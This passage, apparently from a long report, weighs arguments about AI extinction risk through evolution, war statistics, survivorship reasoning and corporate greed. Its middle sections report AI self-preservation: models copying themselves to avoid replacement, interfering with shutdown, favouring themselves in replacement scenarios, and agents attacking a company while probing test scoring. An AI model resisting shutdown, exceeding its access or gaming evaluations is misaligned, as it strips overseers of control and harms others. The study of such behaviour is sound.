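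They use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the differences. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version for general readers, explains how AI development meets all three. Companies offer many different models, new versions descend from old ones, as GPT-3 did from GPT-2, and the market weeds out those that perform badly. So by this minimal definition, Zador and LeCun were wrong to say that AI escapes natural selection.

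Dogs meet the same three conditions, but most are gentle. For many generations, breeders have killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which traits to keep. AI development is closer to domestication, because people decide which systems to build, copy and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. Much of the variation is also deliberate, since engineers redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas animals inherit small random changes from their parents.

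Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, and competed with other systems for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral superintelligent systems could be a grave danger. They also point out that domesticated systems can be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

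Hendrycks expects commercial rivalry to push developers towards dangerous systems even if none of them wants that. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely too, and flying has become far safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. But breeders improved crops for centuries without knowing what a gene was. Their ignorance led to accidents, such as poisonous potatoes, but they could still select for the traits they wanted.

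The comparison with breeding also gives some cause for concern. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication, though he thinks AI systems should have no trace of such an instinct. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, as Darwin remarked in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote. An AI system that knew how its developers chose among models might therefore behave well just to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so it would be circular to explain its selfishness this way.

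That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who needs selection to explain where selfishness comes from. It doesn't answer Russell, because a system that cared only about fetching coffee would have an instrumental reason to hide that fact from anyone who might retrain it. Boudry and Friederich say that instrumental goals are outside the scope of their paper, so they have weakened only one of the two reasons to expect power-seeking machines. Their views moved closer together as they wrote. Friederich now worries less about evolution but still worries about other routes to disaster, while Boudry, the less worried of the two, takes the evolutionary danger more seriously than before. Boudry also doubts the instrumental argument, because he has come to think that talk of an AI's "goals" is misleading.

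### Stories about machines that want to live

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after discovering that researchers were going to replace it. He concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) compares this account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that the firm no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was therefore replacing the chatbot. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself. The essay concludes that chatbots are improvisers. They learn from human text which words are likely to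 come next, so when a prompt sets up a drama about survival, they continue it.

Other tests are open to the same objection. The prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes the situation as a simulation and gives the model two choices. The model must write "superficial thoughts" that users will see, followed by "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. Requiring both public and secret reasoning practically invites the model to invent a character with something to hide.

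When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton about his story, he gave an argument that does not depend on it. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, even if nobody told it to survive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't work like this. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she doesn't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop her.

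Mitchell is right about people, but it is unclear how far her example extends to machines. A person who goes out for coffee takes some money and looks before crossing the road, so she protects herself and her resources in a small way. She goes no further because she also cares about other people, fears the police and doesn't think coffee is worth much trouble. Whether a machine would stop at the same point depends on whether it has comparable restraints, which is what LeCun and Russell were arguing about.

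The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than Mitchell. He told the magazine that a system could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and would fall apart without constant upkeep. A chatbot's words make no difference to whether it continues to exist. He thinks self-preservation can't be a mere subgoal, because a creature that truly cared about existing would put that before your task. This may well be what caring requires, but the instrumental argument needs only self-protective behaviour. Nobody supposes that a chess program cares, yet it defends its king because losing the king loses the game.

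The objection about prompts is a good reason not to infer from the Apollo test that a chatbot has a will to live, but a weaker reason to feel safe. People outside laboratories also write emphatic prompts, and an impatient manager might well tell an agent to succeed no matter what. Mitchell accepts part of this argument. She said that if people gave these systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic even if the systems were only playing a role.

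### Tests of self-preserving behaviour

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some AI models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could complete a task. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the rate reached 97% even with explicit instructions not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that conflicting instructions could explain this. A model told both to finish its work and to allow shutdown must disobey one instruction, and it may misjudge which matters more. If so, the result is not evidence of a wish to survive, and clearer instructions might prevent the interference. The models would still have resisted being switched off because they were trying to complete their task.

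Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such problems in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by looking for inconsistency. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. A consistent model would favor the same system both times. The researchers counted how often a model argued for keeping the old system when it played that system, but for switching when it played the replacement.

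Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. In the role of the existing system, they often raised costs and risks of switching that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same costs in the role of the replacement. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, with no obvious connection to general ability. The inconsistency was most common when the new system was less than two percentage points better, where either decision was defensible.

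These figures are doubtful evidence of self-preservation. The replacement in the scenario is not yet in use and has no position to protect, yet models argued for it just as they argued for the existing system. They may have been making the case for whichever side they were given, as a lawyer would. When Migliarini and colleagues let one model reason at length, its rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9%. This also fits awkwardly with Hinton's argument, since more reasoning might be expected to strengthen the bias if models worked out that they must survive to reach their goals. The low figure for Claude suggests that developers can train most of the behaviour away, as LeCun would predict, at least in a test this simple.

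The most systematic review so far is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as self-preservation, deception and the ability to copy itself. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure and covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points that way but has serious flaws. They stress that the label is not an estimate of probability.

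None of the 19 studies did well on whether its result would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to see what it does. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence was still weak. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. The review covers systems released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues say it does not refute the theoretical argument, since instrumental goals might appear only in more capable systems.

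*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments suggest behaviour which looks like self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing ordinary goals competently, once a system knows enough about its situation and has the tools to act, but that they don't demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's. The research group METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents which attacked the company Hugging Face in July seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how their test was scored. If METR is right, the motive behind this real harm was much closer to the ordinary goal in Russell's coffee example than to HAL's fear of death, though one incident cannot show how often this will happen or how far it could go.

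### Two mistakes about human nature

Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right to object when people expect a superintelligent machine to resent its masters, because that treats the machine as if it were human. But people who feel safe because machines have no resentment are also reasoning from human nature. They assume that great harm requires hostility, as it often does among people. A machine could harm us without hostility, just as a farmer who drains a marsh kills the frogs without having anything against them.

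Setting aside both mistakes, the disagreement is mostly about engineering. LeCun and Russell could agree that a machine feels nothing and still disagree about whether its developers can give it the goals they intend, notice in time if they have failed, and correct it before it can stop them.

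## What the history of war says about survival

Many people who can't see why a machine would hurt them have no trouble believing that other people would. They can point to the history of war, from which people draw three very different conclusions about AI:

- Humans have killed one another by the million and machines have not, so humans are the danger.
- Humanity has survived all its wars, so it will survive AI too.
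- Stronger groups have often destroyed weaker ones, so an AI that is stronger than us may destroy us.

The claim that humans are the danger is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity always survives. War may show how deadly people are, but no war has come close to killing everyone. Someone can hold both views by expecting people to use AI to kill a great many others, but not everyone. That would be a good reason to fear misuse, but it doesn't settle whether losing control of AI could cause extinction.

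### Whether humans are the real danger

The human record of war is terrible. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) compiled data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 and estimated that the deadliest, the Second World War, killed about 73 million people. AI systems acting against their operators' wishes have caused no comparable loss of life.

One danger doesn't shrink because another is worse. Suppose there is a 3% chance this century that people armed with AI kill everyone, and a 5% chance that an AI system does so against its operators' wishes. If the two risks are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the chance that humanity escapes both is 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.15%, so the total risk is 7.85%. If we then learn that people are far more dangerous than we thought, and raise the 3% to 10%, the total rises to 14.5%,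 but the risk from loss of control is still 5% and still calls for precautions.

A low death toll is also poor evidence of safety when something has had no opportunity to kill. Swords had killed millions of people by July 1945, when nuclear weapons had not yet killed anyone. In August, two atomic bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The record of past wars is better evidence than conjecture about what will cause the next mass killing, but it can't settle what could cause extinction. Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in the past. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts that killed at least a million people began about 34 years apart on average. A forecaster should therefore expect people to cause the next million violent deaths, and might reasonably want most of the world's security budget to go on restraining them. But neither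 people nor machines have ever caused human extinction, so the base rate is zero for both. Anyone who thinks that either could kill everyone is relying on a theory about what new technology makes possible, and has to defend that theory on its merits.

Rival countries racing to build military AI might skip safety tests, which would make both a disastrous war and a loss of control over AI more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* describes how AI could make wars more destructive, help a military crisis escalate, or advance sciences such as biology faster than governments can manage. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers loss of control the most direct route to extinction.

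Suppose there is an even chance of such a race. The risk is 5% from misuse and 9% from loss of control if the race happens, and 1% from each if it doesn't. The averages are still 3% and 5%, and the total is still about 7.8%, but an agreement that prevented the race would cut the total to 2%. Two-thirds of that reduction would be in the risk from loss of control. So a person who says humans are the real danger may be right about what needs fixing, but she has no reason to dismiss the danger from machines.

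### Why the worst war so far is a poor guide

Humanity's survival of past wars is reassuring only if future disasters will be of a similar size. But the sizes of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than they are for something like height, and a few of them make up most of the total. Past wars therefore can't rule out a far larger one in the way that measuring a thousand adults rules out the next being ten times the average height. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans' heights varying as the sizes of wars do. The average would still be about 1.7 metres, but 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

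Clauset analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Among those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the share that exceed a given death toll x is roughly proportional to

x^(−0.53).

Wars that kill at least ten times as many people are about 30% as common, and wars that kill at least a hundred times as many are about 9% as common.

When wars vary this much in size, the average is a poor guide to the worst case. Three-quarters of the 95 wars killed fewer than 26,625 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, which alone adds about 175,000 to the average for all 95. A statistician who calculated the average in 1913 could not have predicted from it how deadly the coming wars would be.

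The historical average is also likely to be too low, because the largest wars that the pattern allows are so rare that they may not have happened yet. To estimate the gap, Cirillo and Taleb scaled each past death toll up to today's population and assumed that no war could kill more than everyone alive. Among conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on this scale, the average recorded toll was 17.7 million, but they estimated the true average at 36.9 million, about twice as high.

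Even these methods can't be used to estimate how likely a war is to kill everyone, because no war has come close to doing so. By Cirillo and Taleb's count, the largest share of the world's population killed in any war is 19%, in the fighting around China's Three Kingdoms period. That fighting lasted almost a century, and death tolls from ancient wars are rough guesses. The Second World War killed about 3%. Whether a war could kill everyone depends more on its weapons and reach than on the statistics of past wars. A war in ancient Italy could ruin Gaul, but it would not have affected anyone in Australia. Humanity was bound to survive wars with such limited reach, so its survival is almost no evidence about a danger that can reach every continent.

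Even now, killing everyone would be very hard. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review cites one model in which more than five billion people die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly because smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. Another group of scientists expects less smoke and a milder outcome. People live in so many places that some would probably find food. The review concludes that even nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to cope with other threats.

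That is the strongest part of the survival argument, and it applies to some AI disasters. A war fought with AI weapons would probably leave survivors for the same reasons. But isolation protects people from a famine or a virus partly because neither can search for them. A hostile AI system could search for survivors, and an indifferent one could make the whole environment uninhabitable while pursuing its own goals.

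### Whether war is dying out

The survival argument would be stronger if wars were also becoming rarer or smaller. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the centuries, and that since 1945 the great powers and the developed countries have almost stopped fighting one another, which historians call the long peace. Pinker explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature* that he counts deaths in proportion to population because a larger world contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same, something must have improved. By this measure, at least nine atrocities before the twentieth century may have been worse than the Second World War.

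Clauset replies that dividing battle deaths by the world's population assumes that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population doubled. Because the world's population has grown so fast, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars stay the same. He therefore counts battle deaths without adjusting for population. But anyone worried about extinction has a good reason to divide by population, as Pinker does, because extinction is the death of 100% of the population.

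In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the long peace could be luck. He called a war large if it was among the deadliest quarter of the 95 in the record. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which the danger never changed, keeping each war's real starting year but drawing its size at random from all the sizes in the record. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

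By this test, the post-war pattern would have to last for about 100 years after 2003 before luck became an unconvincing explanation. *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, in Nautilus, gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a model that included where and why countries fought might shorten it. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine has since passed the threshold for a large war. If the danger has not changed, there is a 43% chance in any century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

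Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from a much longer record. Conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, so if such conflicts start at random, a gap of at least 70 years is about as likely as not.

A forum post, *No peace in our time?*, objects that a larger population should have enormous wars more often. It notes that, after adjusting for population, wars that kill the equivalent of ten million people in a world of 7.2 billion should happen about once every 37 years, yet none has happened since 1945 unless the highest estimate of deaths in the Korean War is right. At that rate, a 70-year gap would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the rate has changed.

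These tests could easily miss a real improvement, because there have been so few large wars. Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic shift. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did find changes in the pattern of deaths around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an earlier analysis whose best estimate for the date of a change was also 1950, though 1939 and 1965 were plausible.

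The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. According to the publisher's summary of *Only the Dead* (Braumoeller, 2021), he found that countries started conflicts at a rising rate for nearly two centuries, and that the rate fell only after the Cold War. His research group's page, *Trends in International Warfare*, adds that the chance of an exceptionally deadly war has not fallen since the 1930s. It also reports that the international order strongly influences how often countries start conflicts, so peace could depend on arrangements that governments can strengthen or destroy.

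In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an essay by Taleb, Pinker relies on more than the number of wars. Rich countries have cut conscription and the share of income they spend on their armies, and they no longer plan to fight one another. He also says that conquest of territory has all but vanished, a claim that the invasion of Ukraine has weakened. But he calls the long peace a fact about the past, not a forecast, and accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive. Anyone who cites him as proof that humanity will survive is therefore claiming more than he does.

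### How much a clean record proves

Humanity's survival does set a limit on how large some risks can be. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, at p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. A risk so high that humanity would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long is hard to believe. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest believable risk, or 95% upper bound, is about

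p = 3/n.

| Record without extinction | Years | Highest believable yearly risk | Same risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| Since the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.7% | 98% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT | about 4 | 53% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut fails for such a short record. None of these figures is an estimate of the risk. The real risk since 1945 may have been tiny, but 81 years of survival can't by themselves rule out a danger that would almost certainly kill everyone within a century. Pinker argues that 67 years without the use of nuclear weapons suggest they are very unlikely to be used. By the shortcut formula, that record is compatible with a chance of up to 4.5% a year. His other evidence is more useful. For example, documents from the Cuban Missile Crisis show that both governments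 were desperate to get out of it.

For AI, even the 53% figure gives too much weight to humanity's record of survival. The formula assumes that the danger stays constant, but AI systems become more capable every year. If no system so far could have killed everyone, the record doesn't yet include any years in which humanity survived alongside one that could.

The long human record is much more informative about natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural causes, including undiscovered ones. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000, since at that rate humanity would have had less than about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. It is probably below one in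 87,000, a rate that would have given humanity a one in ten chance of lasting that long. If the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* counts, the risk is probably below one in 870,000.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest fossil-based estimate for mammals puts a typical species' chance of dying out in a given year below one in 500,000. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

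The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller, so they exclude nuclear weapons and AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Modern life can also make a natural hazard worse, for example if a government mistakes a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

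### What survivors cannot see

Another problem with treating survival as evidence is that nobody can observe their own extinction. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance per century that its whole population dies out. After ten centuries, about one planet still has people on it. Its historians can truthfully write that their species has survived every war, but nobody is left on the other planets to record the extinctions. This distortion is called an observation selection effect, because the evidence includes only cases where somebody is alive to collect it.

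Survival can still be evidence of safety. Suppose there are another 1,000 planets where life is perfectly safe. Their historians all write the same sentence, so almost everyone who can write it lives on a safe planet. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Others reply that a person learns nothing from being alive if he could not have observed anything else, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

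Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far this effect could distort their limits. They assumed that a species must develop something like language or science before it can study its own past. If extinction were very likely, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on a short history, but humans look back on a long one. When they assumed that this step could happen by chance at any time, the selection effect changed the limits by less than a factor of two.

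The limits fail only if such a species takes a very long and almost fixed time to develop. The researchers find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

This defence doesn't work for the years since 1945. Historians already existed then, so anyone who looks back from 2026 will find 81 years of survival, however dangerous those years were. It is more useful to look at evidence that doesn't depend on everyone's survival, such as how often nuclear crises nearly led to war, or how often AI systems escape their operators' control without killing anyone. People can count such events whether the danger is large or small, as long as humanity has not yet gone extinct.

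### What conquest can and cannot show

People who fear AI often compare it to the European conquest of the Americas. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital had fallen. The rest of the Americas suffered similar disasters. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population after Europeans arrived, and Pinker writes that European settlement may have killed a further twenty million people by other means. The analogy assumes that superior power is enough to make one group destroy another, and that AI would be to humanity what Cortés was to the Aztecs.

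Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire shows that a large and warlike society can lose everything to a few strangers whose abilities it does not understand, but not how often that happens. People remember the conquest because the result was so extreme, but powerful countries have also traded with weaker neighbours, taxed them or left them alone. To get a base rate, historians would have to count those meetings too, and decide which ones resemble a meeting between people and AI.

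The comparison also exaggerates the danger in some respects. Most of the deaths came from germs that the invaders carried without understanding them. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, so his own men and weapons did not win the war alone. He came for gold and land, and an AI system need not have those goals, though it might have other reasons to take people's resources. Above all, as long as their controls work, developers can test an AI system, change its aims or decide not to build it, whereas the Aztecs had no such power over Cortés.

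In other respects, the comparison may be too mild. The Spanish needed people to work in their fields and mines, so they had a reason to keep some of the conquered alive, and millions of those people's descendants live in Mexico today. A machine that could do all its own work would not have that reason. An AI system might also find human allies, as Cortés did, by offering money or victory to people who cared most about beating their rivals. An older case is perhaps a closer parallel for extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction, possibly by competing with them for food and land rather than by waging war.

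When the Spanish arrived in 1519, the Aztecs could not judge from their past wars whether their capital would survive. They had fought only neighbours with much the same weapons, and the Spanish had steel, cannon and smallpox. The capital had survived every war since its founding in 1325. By the rule of 3/n, those 194 years were good evidence that the yearly risk of its destruction had been below about 1.5%, but only while its enemies were those neighbours.

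## Greed as a reason to believe or dismiss a risk

Many people think AI companies are risking everyone's lives for money. Others agree that the companies are greedy but conclude there is little to fear, because they suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to sell their products. In the *Politico* poll, 26% thought industry talk of AI killing humanity was marketing.

### Opposite conclusions from one premise

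The owners of an AI company would keep most of the profit if their gamble succeeded, but everyone would share the loss if it failed. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how this might look to one employee. An OpenAI researcher may expect AI to kill everyone, but also expect Google to build it if OpenAI closes. By staying, she hardly changes the risk and earns a six- or seven-figure salary. If enough people reason this way, they can destroy the world together while each acts in their own interest.

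The opposite argument is that AI companies benefit from fear. An executive who warns that his product might end the world is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Fear can also lead to rules that favor big companies. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. If the law made every developer pay for a $10 million safety audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend half.

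Both arguments could be right, since a company might exaggerate a danger in public and still be careless about the part that is real. Greed helps predict what people in a company will do and say, but not what their technology can do.

In December 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used greed to explain the fear of superintelligent AI. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI behaved like a technology start-up, which tries to grow exponentially and crush its competitors. He had once found it odd that such a clever machine could not consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that the people who run corporations don't do this either, because the market does not reward them for it. He concluded that billionaires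 expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. He worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such an AI.

Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that a likeness between two things does not show that one of them is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that people will never build such plants. Chiang's comparison may even support the fear he wanted to explain away. The people who run corporations can reflect on what they are doing, yet he says they still chase market share regardless of the damage, so the ability to reflect does not guarantee restraint. He also says that society has failed to teach corporations ethics, which, if true, is a reason to doubt that corporations will teach ethics to their machines.

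Another version of the argument does not require anyone to be lying. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms such as surveillance and disinformation, but they accept that most of those who raise the alarm are probably sincere. A company whose products spread disinformation could benefit from the diversion without having planned it.

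### Why profit looks like harm

Many people distrust profit before they hear anything about AI. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies in which Americans tended to assume that whatever is good for a business is bad for society. In the first study, participants rated large American companies. They assumed worse conduct from the companies they thought were more profitable, although expert assessments showed the opposite pattern (Jarrett, 2017, *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias*).

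Bet On It's *The Psychology of People Against Profit* gives figures from an earlier version of the research. People tended to think that more profitable companies benefited society less, with a correlation of −0.62 between perceived profit and perceived benefit across 40 companies and −0.67 across whole industries. However, 30% of participants associated higher profits with companies that did more good.

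Companies differ in many ways besides profit, so the researchers also described imaginary organisations and changed only one detail. One organisation in the earlier version collected donated blood plasma and sold it to hospitals. Some participants read that it was a for-profit corporation, others that it was a non-profit. The same activities seemed more harmful to participants when the organisation was for-profit. In another study, participants thought a company could raise its long-run profits by doing more harm to society.

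People became less suspicious of companies when the researchers prompted them to consider how long-run profits might depend on good products, fair treatment of staff and reputation. Without that prompt, they judged companies much as they did when asked to assume that customers had few choices and knew nothing about a firm's reputation. They easily saw how a desire for profit might lead a company to cheat, but seldom thought of how it might lead one to behave well.

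*Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism* (Barcellos and Emett, 2025) found similar distrust in a survey of 1,225 Americans. On average, respondents believed that 47% of public companies had published unreliable accounts in the previous year, whereas only about 6% correct their accounts in a typical year. The real gap is probably smaller, because respondents also counted companies that should have corrected their accounts but did not. In an experiment with 300 people, those who thought about large companies saw a stronger profit motive and were more cynical than those who thought about small ones. AI companies are among the largest in the world, so they should attract plenty of cynicism whatever they say about extinction.

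Distrust of profit can do harm. Tuck School of Business' *Loving Capitalism, Hating Profit* describes a breast cancer charity that dismissed the for-profit company organising its fundraising walks. The charity then ran the walks itself, and its revenue fell by $60 million.

These findings are a good reason to question the feeling that a profitable company must be dangerous. But the incentives that make greedy companies behave well are poor at preventing extinction. A restaurant owner who poisons his customers will lose them to the place next door, so even a greedy one keeps his kitchen clean. If an AI company killed everyone, no customers would be left to switch to a competitor. Its owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the harm. Customers could punish the company for smaller accidents, but this would help prevent extinction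 only if those accidents came first.

### Putting a price on lives

People are especially angry when a company weighs lives against money. In the 1970s, Ford estimated that moving the Pinto's fuel tank to reduce fires in rear-end collisions would cost $137.5 million, or $11 a car. Ford valued each death at $200,000, the average court award at the time, and decided the change was not worth the cost. After a crash that killed one person and severely injured another, a jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims. In a similar case against General Motors, jurors awarded $101 million and said they had added the last million as an exclamation point.

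In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) thinks Ford used the wrong price for a death. American regulators use a much higher figure, based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 10,000 people each face a one in 10,000 chance of death and would each pay $900 to remove it, they would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The choice of price can reverse a decision. If a repair costs $100 million and would prevent 100 deaths, its benefit is worth only $20 million at $200,000 a death, but $900 million at $9 million a death.

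Viscusi tested whether the value a company puts on life affects how jurors punish it, first with 489 adults eligible for jury service and later with another 197. In the first study, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), participants read about car accidents in which the company had or had not weighed the cost of a safety feature against the risk. They were more likely to award punitive damages if it had. They also awarded more, not less, when the company had put a higher value on life, apparently because they wanted to send it a message by going above its own figure. If a company had valued a life at $1 million, for example, a penalty of $2 million might seem enough, but if it had used $7 million, the penalty might need to be $10 million.

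The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues explain such anger by sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money. For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), they asked people to judge a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose between two dying boys, they thought better of him for deliberating. They evidently found it shameful even to weigh a child's life against money, but saw choosing between two children as a tragedy that deserved careful thought.

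If people judge AI in this way, their reaction to a risk of extinction will depend on what might be gained by taking it. Many would be outraged if an executive even weighed that risk against his company's profits, because he would be comparing lives with money. They would probably object less to a scientist who weighed the same risk against a cure for ageing, because the cure would also save lives.

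Executives who publicly estimate the chance of a catastrophe invite this outrage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10% and 25%. Someone who knowingly imposes a risk deserves more blame, but if the public is angry only at companies that state a number, others will learn not to estimate the risk. Viscusi suspects that this happened at General Motors, where employees had a list of words to avoid in memos, including "dangerous", "defect" and "safety".

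Lawsuits can't make an AI company careful about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and no company could pay the damages. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. At $9 million per death, that would cost $720 trillion, and even at $1 million it would cost $80 trillion.

### What a warning is worth

A greedy company might warn about a real danger or an imaginary one. Its warning is worthless as evidence only if the company is equally likely to give it in both cases. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which evidence should change a belief only to the extent that the evidence is more or less likely when the belief is true than when it is false.

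Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI threatens human survival. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, she would expect 50 to be dangerous and 950 to be safe. If an AI company would issue a warning in 60% of the worlds of each kind, she would hear it in 30 of the dangerous worlds and 570 of the safe ones. Dangerous worlds are still 5% of those 600, so the warning should not change her estimate.

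Now suppose the company would warn in 80% of the dangerous worlds but only 40% of the safe ones. She would hear a warning in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones, so her belief should rise to 40 out of 420, or about 9.5%. A very greedy company might raise this many false alarms, but its warning would still nearly double the probability of danger. She would hear nothing in 10 dangerous worlds and 570 safe ones, so silence should lower her belief to 1.7%.

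A company's warning is a reason to feel safer only if the company is more likely to give it when there is no danger. This might happen if the company advertises imaginary dangers and hides real ones, as tobacco companies hid the risks of smoking. If it would warn in 20% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones, a listener who thought danger was 5% likely should lower that to about 2.6% after hearing the warning. Someone who says only "they would say that anyway" is claiming that the warning is equally likely in both cases, so she should keep the belief she had before she heard it.

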